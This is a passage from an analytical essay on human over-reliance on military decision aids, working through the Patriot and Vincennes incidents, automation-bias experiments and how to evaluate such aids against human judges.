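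In April, another Patriot battery shot down the US Navy pilot Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). The US Army Research Laboratory put Patriot's friendly-fire rate in the campaign at 18% of engagements, which matches Fox News's count of two friendly aircraft and nine Iraqi missiles. The rate covers only cases in which a battery fired, so it leaves out any in which the software mislabelled a friendly aircraft and the crew held fire.

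Theodore Postol, a physicist and long-standing critic of Patriot, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that with the Iraqi air force grounded, there was never a reason to fire at an aeroplane. The arithmetic of this base-rate argument is right, since every alarm about an aircraft is false if no aircraft is hostile, however good the aid. But it would not have saved the Tornado, because the screen showed it to the crew as a missile. They needed to know how likely an Iraqi anti-radiation missile was, and the worldwide criteria did not account for that.

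### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian gunboats. The plane was an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, with some 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official investigation, which compared the tapes from the ship's Aegis system with the crew's testimony (Fogarty, 1988, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*).

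| | Data in Aegis | What members of the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | A Mode II code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet | Descending as it came close |
| Speed near the end | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Position | Inside the civilian air corridor, 3.4 miles from its centre line | Leaving its route for an attack position |

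Mode II is military, while both civilian and military aircraft can send Mode III. The corridor was 20 miles wide, but the captain had seen airliners keep to its centre line, so he found the aircraft's distance from that line suspicious.

The large Aegis screens in front of the captain could show a track's label, position, course and speed, but not its altitude in real time. To read the altitude, an operator had to select the track and look at a smaller text display on a console. The captain did not normally use his own text display and relied on operators he considered better trained to read it. During the final minutes, his large screen stayed on the gunboats.

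The crew supplied the aircraft's identity. When it first crossed the coast, an operator classified it as "unknown, assumed enemy". About three minutes later, the identification supervisor saw the Mode II code and reported a possible F-14, and another crew member typed "F-14" beside the track on a large screen. The code had appeared on a separate device for querying transponders and was never in the Aegis track file. The supervisor had to set by hand the area from which this device accepted replies, and he had left it on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the code and unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried it to the ship.

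Later accounts describe the case differently. Kahn and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Aegis "identified the aircraft in question as a civilian aircraft". A 2026 article by Kahn and colleagues adds that the crew rejected this output, and uses the case to show how algorithm aversion can cause harm. The investigation report does not support either statement. In his endorsement of the report, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could tell one type of aircraft from another, and that this was "still a matter for human judgment". Aegis held correct data from which a person might have inferred that the aircraft was an airliner, but Aegis did not infer this itself, so the crew had no such advice to reject.

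The false reports of a descent came from people. The petty officer who made most of them had a display that would have shown the altitude steadily increasing. Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led him to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty also allowed for a simpler explanation, that the petty officer had read out the range and others had taken it for altitude, or that he had confused the two figures himself. The captain's air-warfare officer passed the reports on without looking at the display in front of him. He had worked with these colleagues before, and explained, "I had no reason to doubt them." Several operators later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The aircraft had climbed through this height while still more than 25 miles from the ship, and the tapes show it descending through 7,800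 feet only after the missiles had hit.

Crowe repeated the mistakes in his first public statement. He said the airliner was diving, outside its corridor and travelling at more than 500 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

Other people read the signs correctly. An officer on the Vincennes saw the aircraft slowly climbing and called out that it might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two crew members thought it was a regular civilian flight, and their captain judged that it posed no threat to his ship.

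Over-reliance on Aegis therefore does not explain the shootdown. Algorithm aversion also explains it poorly, since nobody appears to have distrusted the system's figures, and the F-14 label began with a machine reading that a person attached to the wrong aircraft. The air-warfare officer relied too much on his colleagues' reports, which he could have checked at a glance. This is the same mistake as over-reliance on an aid, except that the source was human. Fogarty thought that the captain might not have fired if he had used only the data from Aegis.

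The senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist of US Central Command thought that the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching, had left an airfield that Iran's air force also used, and had not answered repeated warnings. He also cited the investigation's finding that only about 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire.

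### How the Army and the Navy organised trust

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot and Aegis because the two systems offer similar levels of automation. In both, operators can identify tracks by hand, let the software assign identities, let it pick out threats for a person to engage, or let it fire by itself unless a person stops it. Aegis crews can switch on automatic identification and other functions separately, through the "doctrine" settings described earlier. The Army and the Navy developed different habits in using these systems.

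Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because a ballistic missile leaves so little time to respond. Critics said training emphasised rote drills over judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also gave crews reason to trust it. In some of the 2003 incidents the system was only in semi-automatic mode, so a person confirmed the decision to engage a misidentified track. The Navy, by contrast, assigns several qualified sailors to identify a track even when the software could do it, and a 1991 training manual warned them that IFF equipment might be malfunctioning.

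The same manual shows that the difference had limits. Its rule for sailors, if time was short and no correct IFF reply arrived, was that "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Patriot's software also counted a missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile. A service can therefore prefer human judgement and still give its people a rule that fails in the same way as the computer's.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that Army policy built in a bias towards the system and Navy policy a bias towards the human, and that neither removed the risk. Their description of the training is persuasive, but it cannot show how much difference the training made, because it rests on a few accidents 15 years apart, in different wars and against different threats, and the Navy manual dates from after the Vincennes incident. For Patriot, their account does add that the crew's trust came from general Army practice,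 which the Tornado inquiry could only suggest.

### Whether the verdict is only hindsight

Critics of the term can object that "over-reliance" is a judgment made after something has gone wrong. If the Tornado had been an anti-radiation missile, the crew's quick response would have looked like good training. Crowe defended the captain of the Vincennes similarly, arguing that the captain had no other prudent course given what was in his mind at the time. Research cited in the 2026 article by Kahn and colleagues gives the objection some support, because it shows that people blame harmful actions more than harmful inaction, even when the outcomes are equal. Inquiries may therefore be quicker to condemn a crew that trusted a false alarm than one that ignored a true one.

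But the definition does not depend on the outcome. In the example of the 1,000 aircraft, a crew that fires at every alarm because it believes alarms are usually true is over-relying on the aid before the first aircraft appears, and equally so on the nine occasions when the target really is hostile. An assessor can use the aid's error rates and a reasonable estimate of the base rate to work out how likely an alarm is to be true, then compare that with how strongly crews believe alarms in exercises. Kahn and colleagues used a related method in their 2026 study, in which people identified a target, received advice and could then change their answer.

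There were warnings about Patriot before its friendly-fire incidents. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the problem behind the incidents was "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. SpaceNews reports that the Board's criticisms included poor combat identification and too much autonomy for the system. The full report was classified and the public summary came out in 2005, so the public evidence shows that people knew of a weakness, but not whether anyone had measured it.

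Choosing the right base rate is the harder part of measuring reliance in advance. At least 1,775 commercial flights crossed the area around the Gulf in one week of July 1988, which suggests that an unidentified aircraft was very probably an airliner. Yet of the 150 aircraft that US ships challenged by radio in the month before the shootdown, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were commercial. Both figures come from Fogarty. The figure for challenges depends on how well the ships had already filtered out ordinary traffic, and neither figure describes departures from Bandar Abbas, where fighters and airliners shared a runway. Fixing the comparison group before an exercise at least prevents an assessor from choosing one afterwards to suit the result.

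Error rates also don't settle who is to blame. Crist gave the Vincennes's air-warfare officer a letter of censure for failing to make sure his information was accurate. Crowe recommended against the letter, and the Secretary of Defense ordered it withdrawn. Neither disputed that the tapes showed a climbing aircraft, but Crist and Crowe disagreed about what the Navy could fairly expect of an officer who had less than two minutes to check.

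## Why operators trust these aids too much: causes and experiments

In the last minutes before the Vincennes fired, its air-warfare officer did not look at a display in front of him that would have shown the airliner climbing. People similarly miss software mistakes, often with the correct information close at hand. Most of researchers' explanations apply to any automation, but rule-based aids add some difficulties of their own.

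### How trust outgrows reliability

If an aid is right day after day, every check confirms it, and operators gradually turn their attention to something else. If an aid is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and a proper check takes a minute, an operator who checks everything will work for nearly 17 hours, on average, to find one mistake. In a 2010 research review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced complacency and automation bias to the way people divide their attention.

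Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A better aid can therefore make each remaining mistake more dangerous. If an aid's mistakes fall from 10 in 1,000 to 3, but the share that operators catch falls from 80% to 20%, the number they miss rises from 2 to 2.4.

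Checking also takes time away from other work. An officer who is watching one aircraft can easily spare 30 seconds for a radio call about it. With twelve aircraft on the screen, making the same call about each would take six minutes, and the officer may have only two. When the workload is heavy, something else goes unwatched during each check, and when time is short, the answer may come too late to use. Accepting more labels unchecked is then partly reasonable, but it becomes over-reliance when the officer believes the unchecked labels as firmly as the checked ones.

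The output of a rule-based aid can also look like a proof. Each line of the trace follows from the one before, so a reader who finds no mistake in the reasoning may feel that the conclusion is safe. On the ship with the faulty navigation system, an officer could confirm that rules 2, 3 and 4 all applied correctly and become more confident about engaging an airliner, without having checked the navigation data. A learned model that returns only a score doesn't give this reassurance.

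Some indirect evidence supports this. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, write that the designs that best reduce automation bias make people question the output and verify it independently. They add that simplistic and mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. A direct test would give two groups the same false recommendation, one with a rule trace and one without, and compare how many in each group accepted it.

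Users may also assume that the system has checked its inputs. In a database, the word "barracks" looks the same whether an analyst confirmed the entry last week or typed it ten years ago. Ordinary software encourages this assumption because it checks some things, such as whether a date is possible or a required field is empty. A false entry can pass these checks, because they test only its form. The problem affects any system that uses stored records, but it is worse in a rule-based aid, which usually treats an entry as certain and draws further conclusions from it.

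Finally, when several people handle the same recommendation, each can assume that somebody else has checked it. Suppose an officer who knows that nobody else will look at a record has an 80% chance of checking it properly. A false record then gets through 20% of the time. If three officers share the job and relying on one another cuts each one's chance of checking to 10%, it gets through 73% of the time. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) lists accountability among the ethical pitfalls to which decision-support systems are particularly vulnerable.

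| Cause | Specific to rule-based aids? | Tested in the experiments described here? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention moves away from what seldom fails | No | Partly: people missed more events with an aid than without one |
| Checking costs time, and pressure raises the cost | No | Only in combination with harder images |
| A chain of rules looks like proof | Yes | No |
| Users assume that the system has checked its inputs | Partly | No, but one experiment used an aid that lacked a relevant fact |
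| Many people share the responsibility | No | Yes, with pairs of students |

Some errors that look like misplaced trust have other causes. Alberdi (2009) argues that the term "over-reliance" can mislead people about why operators err, and that the usual responses, training and new procedures, do not address every cause. For example, a small drone that the radar software misses may also be hard to see on the screen, in which case the operator would have missed it without the aid too. To tell whether trust in the aid caused an error, researchers need a comparison group that does the same task unaided.

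### What students and pilots did with a fallible aid

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment with such a group. She published it with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999, and it is one of the studies that led to the idea of automation bias. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator on a desktop computer. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. They also had to press the correct button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point.

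Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always correct. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, out of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
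| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Both groups faced the same unannounced events, so the difficulty of the events cannot explain the gap between 2.44 and 0.18. Students with the aid were less vigilant, although they still noticed more than half of these events. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none.

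Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) concluded that the difference was cause for alarm about modern cockpit design. But the group with the aid did better overall, because the aid helped with the 88 ordinary events.

The totals also show that the students added little to the aid. A student who always obeyed it, and did nothing when it was silent, would have scored 88, while the real students averaged 88.67. On average they corrected between five and six of the aid's 12 failures, but they lost almost as many points through mistakes on events it had announced correctly.

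The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. An officer can therefore underestimate an aid and still rely on it too much, and may learn nothing new from a general warning that software makes mistakes. Students who said the aid had let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. But they answered that question after the experiment, so their performance may have influenced what they said.

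In a second experiment, Skitka tested whether another person would help. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in pairs, with a co-pilot who was supposed to help monitor the display. The experimenters also gave the co-pilots 75 multiplication problems to work on. The pairs did no better than the students working alone. This fits the idea that people do less when they share responsibility, but the multiplication problems are a simpler explanation.

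Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message. Explaining automation bias to them in advance did help. Those students followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events as the others.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers noticed this only in a later analysis, so it does not show that strengthening a pilot's sense of accountability would improve performance. In 2024, Kahn and colleagues concluded from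 a separate case study that interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

Some of the pilots in the experiment also "remembered" signals that had never appeared, because they expected them. After a real accident, an operator may sincerely report checking a display and seeing something it never showed. Investigators therefore need recordings, as they had for the Vincennes.

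### When the aid lacks a fact

In the early 2000s the US Navy was developing the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that a controller could redirect in flight to a newly discovered target. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain describe an experiment on whether software should recommend which missile to redirect. This experiment comes closer than the flight simulator one to the problem of sound rules working on bad data.

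Sixty-four students each completed two trials on paper. Each trial showed a grid of missiles and targets, with the time left to redirect each missile that could reach a new target. The students had to circle the best missile to redirect. In one trial, the grid also had symbols ranking the possible missiles. A fixed formula calculated the ranking from the time to impact, the priority of each missile and target, and how long a missile could loiter.

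For half of the students this ranking was wrong because they had received a piece of intelligence that affected the choice, and the formula had no way of including it. The ranking was correct for the data the formula did use.

Students decided significantly faster with the ranking than without it, but they were not significantly more accurate overall. They made more mistakes when the ranking was wrong than when it was right (*p* = 0.024, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 2.4% of the time). A wrong ranking did not slow them down. They would probably have taken longer if they had noticed the conflict and stopped to resolve it.

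Students with the wrong ranking also had an extra fact to consider, which may have made their problem harder and contributed to their mistakes, whatever the ranking showed. Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that their test of accuracy does not establish cause and effect. The experiment also lacked the pressure of a real control room, and none of the participants had controlled such a missile, since the system did not yet exist.

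Cummings and Guerlain nevertheless used the result to divide the work in their next prototype. The software would find every missile that had enough fuel and the right warhead, and the controller would choose among them without a recommendation. Searching 128 missiles for those that meet fixed conditions is tedious for a person and easy for a program, but the final choice may depend on something only the controller knows.

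### Does knowing about AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether military aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They began with five practice rounds, in which they learned whether each answer was right.

Participants then had ten timed rounds, with 10 seconds to answer, or 7 in the more difficult second half, and part of the aircraft was hidden. They gave an answer, received advice and could then change it. The survey attributed the advice to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. In one of the nine experimental conditions, participants received no advice.

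People changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. They followed the human analyst more readily than the AI when the adviser was well tested, but preferred the AI when the adviser was still in training.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle of the scale and 16% for those at the top. They explain this pattern through the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. On this account, beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and those who know most rely on it appropriately.

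The percentages count every change of answer, so they do not establish this on their own. Someone who corrects a mistake after good advice raises the figure as much as someone who abandons a correct answer after bad advice. The curve therefore measures reliance, whether justified or not, and the 25% at its peak could include many sensible changes.

An additional analysis provides better evidence. It covers people who did badly in practice, and counts only the changes that turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. The share of these changes that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as people's background in AI increased.

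Few participants scored near the top of the scale, which also weakens the estimate. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index whose highest recorded score was 0.86, and only 25 people got both knowledge questions completely right. The 16% figure therefore depends heavily on the shape of the curve that Horowitz and Kahn fitted to everyone else.

In the harder rounds, people changed their answers about 3 to 4 percentage points more often. Those rounds both allowed less time and hid more of the aircraft, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of time pressure from that of a poorer view. It may also be right to rely more on advice when the picture is worse. Similarly, it makes sense that people who failed every practice round changed their answers after AI advice more often (over 25% of the time) than those with perfect scores (18%).

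### West Point cadets and civilians

To see whether people with military training would do better, Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft test in May 2025 to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier international survey, all aged 25 or younger with some university education.

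The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians did. They were more enthusiastic about its benefits but more doubtful about its accuracy. When asked whether AI is generally more accurate than people, more cadets disagreed than agreed, by about 7 percentage points, while more civilians agreed than disagreed, by about 27 points.

The main comparison, in the version of the paper dated May 2026, covered only AI advice given in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Kahn and colleagues then looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice scores, age and sex. Their estimates were 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%).

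They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. They conclude that the cadets were better calibrated, but that whatever made them less prone to automation bias had not made them more willing to accept good advice.

Across all the rounds, cadets also responded more than civilians to how the survey described the adviser. According to the text, cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in training, compared with 11.7% and 11.4% for civilians. The paper's descriptive tables give higher overall rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, and the text does not explain the discrepancy. In both sets of figures, cadets changed their answers less often than civilians.

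Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to testing as a sign of justified confidence. That response would be sensible in real life, where a tested system is usually more reliable. In the experiment it brought no benefit, because the researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct, regardless of how they had described the adviser.

### Checking the West Point figures

The two results for wrong advice look further apart than they are because they are shares of different totals. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so there should be about 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 easier trials with AI advice for civilians and 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 for cadets. The paper reports 1,592 and 516, so its totals evidently include both right and wrong advice. The advice was wrong about half the time, so the shares can be recalculated using about half of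 each total.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Wrong advice followed | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Estimated share of wrong-advice rounds | 18% | 8% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated share of correct-advice rounds | 90% | 89% |

The recalculated shares for wrong advice agree closely with the adjusted estimates, but the shares for correct advice cannot describe real rejections. A person can reject correct advice only after first giving the wrong answer. For these shares to describe real rejections, the cadets' first answers would have to have been wrong at least 89% of the time in a choice between two options, although they had got 77% right in practice.

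The definition of "following" advice probably explains the anomaly. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following it only if they changed their answer to match. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received matching advice and kept their answer would then count as having rejected the advice. The paper mentions selecting cases in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but the totals are too large for the researchers to have applied that filter throughout.

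The published figures therefore do not show that cadets and civilians reject good advice equally often. By subtraction, about 29 of the cadets' trials and 78 of the civilians' ended with a change to the right answer. The rate at which each group accepted good advice depends on how many of its first answers were wrong. If first answers had been as accurate as in the practice rounds, cadets would have needed correcting in about 59 trials and accepted the correction in about half of them, while civilians would have needed it in about 382 and accepted it in about a fifth. The true numbers will differ because the practice rounds had no time limit and nothing hidden, but the groups could still differ greatly despite their almost identical percentages. The researchers recorded the participants' first answers, which would show whether they did.

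The finding on wrong advice holds up better. Wrong advice can mislead only a person whose first answer was right. The cadets probably had more right first answers, and so more opportunities to be misled, yet they followed wrong advice less often. However, the finding rests on only 20 cases among the cadets. The simple comparison also treats every trial as independent, although each person contributed several. The difference is still significant in the analysis that adjusts for this, but the statistical support is weaker.

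It is less clear why the cadets did better. They may have been better at identifying aircraft, and so needed the advice less. In practice they got 77% right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing. The adjusted analysis includes the practice score, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. Background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice once the analysis accounted for whether people were cadets or civilians, so the result gives little support to the idea that AI education made the difference.

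Language models also became widely used between the two surveys, which took place in 2022 and 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and that the average person is still at an early stage of learning about AI. They accept that the cadets scored higher for AI background partly because they were surveyed later. Testing a group of civilians in the same year as the cadets would have avoided the problem.

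The experiment did not measure errors of omission. Participants who received no advice could not revise their answers, so the results could not show whether people stop looking when an aid gives no advice. In Skitka's experiments, explaining automation bias had no effect on errors of omission.

The experiment also could not measure calibration in the strict sense of trust that follows reliability. The advice was right about half the time throughout, which is no better than chance when there are two possible answers, and the survey did not tell participants the error rate. Someone who ignored every recommendation would have been no less accurate on average, yet the analysis would have classed much of that behaviour as algorithm aversion.

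Cadets also have less experience than the officers who now use these systems. Kahn and colleagues suggest repeating the test with non-commissioned officers, mid-career officers and members of other services. They cite research by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, whose military participants trusted AI in principle but had conservative views about its proper use and oversight. These are opinions about AI in general, and Skitka's students showed that a low opinion of an aid may have little effect on behaviour.

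### Too much trust or too little

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, calls over-reliance the chief danger when people and machines work together. She argues that placing a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. The early experiments support her, since both students and pilots missed mistakes they could have found on their own instruments.

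Under-use can also be dangerous. Kahn gives the example of a US Navy F/A-18 taking off by catapult from an aircraft carrier. The pilot must keep both hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle, and manual correction makes a crash more likely. Kahn also thinks armed forces may manage over-reliance better than companies do, because they can test systems thoroughly and closely control training and procedures.

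The evidence that under-use is at least as common as over-trust is currently weak. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, but this comparison depends on the count of rejections, which is doubtful. In the larger survey, people kept their first answer 77% of the time after receiving advice, but that figure includes every case in which the advice agreed with them.

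Whether under-use is as harmful as over-reliance depends on how serious each kind of error is. In Skitka's first experiment, the aid produced about 11.2 more correct responses to ordinary events and about 6.2 more errors on the events it handled badly. Students therefore do better with the aid if all errors are equally serious, but better without it if the errors it causes are more than about 1.8 times as serious as the ones it prevents. For an air-defence aid, the answer would also depend on how rare hostile aircraft are.

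The studies may disagree partly because people received the advice at different points in the task. Skitka's students followed about 65% of wrong instructions, whereas the civilians in the aircraft test followed about 18% of wrong advice. The students received each instruction while busy with a joystick and before making their own judgement. The civilians had already committed to an answer when they received the advice, which tends to make people slower to change their answer. Some designers have users answer first for this reason, to reduce over-reliance. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the gap cannot be attributed to timing alone.

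Many military aids present their answer before the user has formed a judgment. Patriot showed its crew a missile symbol, and Maven draws a box around a vehicle. The rates from the aircraft test, 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians, may well be too low for such systems.

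## Comparing an aid with other judges, before it is fielded and when it gives advice

Skitka could tell that an automated aid made students less vigilant only because a second group did the same task without it. An armed force choosing an aid needs the same kind of comparison, and so does an officer deciding whether to act on one recommendation. Before the aid is fielded, testers can compare it with other judges on many cases whose answers they know. An officer using it in service has only one case and doesn't know the answer, so they have to compare the recommendation with a second opinion.

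### What a fair test needs

A complete test compares the rule-based aid, a learned model built for the same task, people working alone, and people working with the aid. Many evaluations include only people with the aid and people without it. They can show that people do better with the aid, but not whether the aid would do better still if nobody overruled it.

All the competitors have to judge the same cases in the same time. Analysts remember cases they have seen, so testers can give each case to half the analysts with the aid and half without it, then swap the groups for the next case.

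The testers must also get the right answers from a source that none of the competitors used. Suppose a database wrongly lists a school as a barracks, and a rule-based aid recommends striking it. If the testers look up the answer in the same database, they will mark the aid's recommendation as correct. A panel of senior analysts is also a weak standard, because they probably trained the analysts taking the test and may share their habits.

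Testers should not correct the data beforehand, because a test on corrected data measures only how good the aid's rules are. If one stored position in 200 is wrong in service, about one in 200 should be wrong in the test.

An aid also needs to be tested under different operating conditions. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) recommend this in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, along with telling users where the aid does badly. They give the example of a model that learned to find flooded buildings in aerial images of Houston but would not necessarily work on images of Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. They also cite research showing that few tactical or operational models, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. An aid that predicts where a missile will land is therefore much easier to test than one that predicts what an enemy commander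 will do.

### How the cost of errors changes the winner

Suppose a navy is choosing between two air-defence aids and tests both on 1,000 aircraft, 10 of them hostile. Aid A misses one hostile aircraft and raises 50 false alarms. Aid B misses three and raises 10 false alarms. The table gives each false alarm a weight of one and includes, for comparison, a program that never flags anything.

| | Aid A | Aid B | Never flags |
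|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile aircraft missed | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| False alarms | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Aircraft classified correctly | 94.9% | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| Total cost if a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total cost if a miss is 50 times as bad | 100 | 160 | 500 |

Accuracy alone is a poor way to choose an aid, because the useless program has the highest accuracy. Aid B is better when a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, and aid A is better when a miss is 50 times as bad. The two aids are equal when a miss is 20 times as bad, each with a weighted error total of 70.

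The navy should settle the ratio before anyone sees the results, because a supplier who knows them can choose a ratio that favours its product. The ratio also depends on what the crew does after an alarm. A false alarm does little harm if the crew only makes a radio call, but it may kill everyone on an airliner if the crew fires.

*Helping Humans and Computers Fight Together* (Bellotti, 2021) proposes a related practice from the software industry called an error budget. In military use, this would be the number of errors that can occur in a given period before they endanger the mission. Bellotti, an engineer at a defence software company, argues that nobody should use AI where its current error rate exceeds the tolerance for error.

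The mix of cases can also reverse the result. If the testers used 500 hostile and 500 harmless aircraft, and each aid kept the same error rates, aid A would miss 50 hostile aircraft and raise about 25 false alarms, while aid B would miss 150 and raise about five. Aid A would then be the better choice unless a false alarm were more than five times as bad as a miss. But a navy that bought aid A on that evidence might find it the worse choice at sea, where the mix of aircraft may be different.

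But a test with a realistic share of hostile aircraft contains very few of them. With only ten, luck could easily explain the difference between catching nine and catching seven. To tell the aids apart reliably, testers would need about 60 hostile aircraft, which means 6,000 flights at the real rate of one in 100. They can instead add hostile cases, measure the two error rates separately, and calculate the total harm from errors using the real proportions. This method is sound for software but less safe for people, who probably watch more closely when half the aircraft are hostile than when one in 100 is.

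### Simple formulas against experts

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies in which clinicians and simple statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as how patients would respond to treatment. The formulas nearly always did as well as the clinicians or better. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies. Formulas were clearly better in between a third and a half of them, experts were clearly better in at most about one in six, and the two were roughly level in the rest.

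The formulas often had less information than the experts, but they were more consistent, which was their main advantage. A formula gives a fact the same weight every time, while a person may weigh it heavily in one case and forget it in the next. A rule-based aid has this advantage too.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, state Meehl's claim formally. For the claim to hold, the formula must be better than the person both at recognising the condition when it is present and at ruling it out when it is absent. This is a stronger claim than higher overall accuracy. A judge who is better on both counts remains the better choice however serious each kind of error is. Neither aid A nor aid B is better than the other on both counts, so the navy has to decide how bad a miss is.

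Meehl also recognised an exception, known as the broken-leg case. A formula may correctly predict that a professor goes to the cinema on most Tuesdays, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. Similarly, a military officer may know from a phone call that a village is holding a wedding, but the aid may have no field for entering that information.

People too often think they have found a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the formula doesn't take into account. Suppose a formula is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and an officer has such a fact in two of the ten it gets wrong. Overruling the formula in those two cases raises the score to 92. If the officer also overrules it in eight other cases on hunches no better than chance, the formula will have been right in about seven of the eight, and the score falls to 86. An armed force can limit unjustified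 overruling by asking officers to write down the fact that justifies each decision to overrule the aid.

Meehl's kind of evidence applies only partly to war. The formulas worked on tasks that recurred many times with known outcomes, so researchers could fit them to past cases and check the results. Calculating fuel or weapon effects is this kind of task, but judging an enemy's intentions is not. An enemy also has a reason to defeat the formula, which a patient normally does not. For example, opponents who learn that an aid ignores anything slower than 300 knots will send something slower.

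Learned models have the same weakness. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) warns that models trained on a fixed set of images can quickly become obsolete as adversaries modify their equipment and use deception. Pierson used to direct analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government. She adds that targeting needs finer distinctions than general analysis, such as telling a T-72 tank from a T-90, and that the labelled images needed for this are hard to obtain and keep up to date. A comparison between an aid and its users therefore goes out of date, and testers should repeat it when the enemy, the region or the season changes.

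### The published figures for Maven

The best-known military comparison comes from tests of Project Maven's object recognition, which Bloomberg reported in 2024. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of that report, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps were correct 84% of the time. Maven's training images came largely from deserts, and its success rate dropped elsewhere. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, puts its success rate for tanks at about 60% in good weather and 30% in snow.

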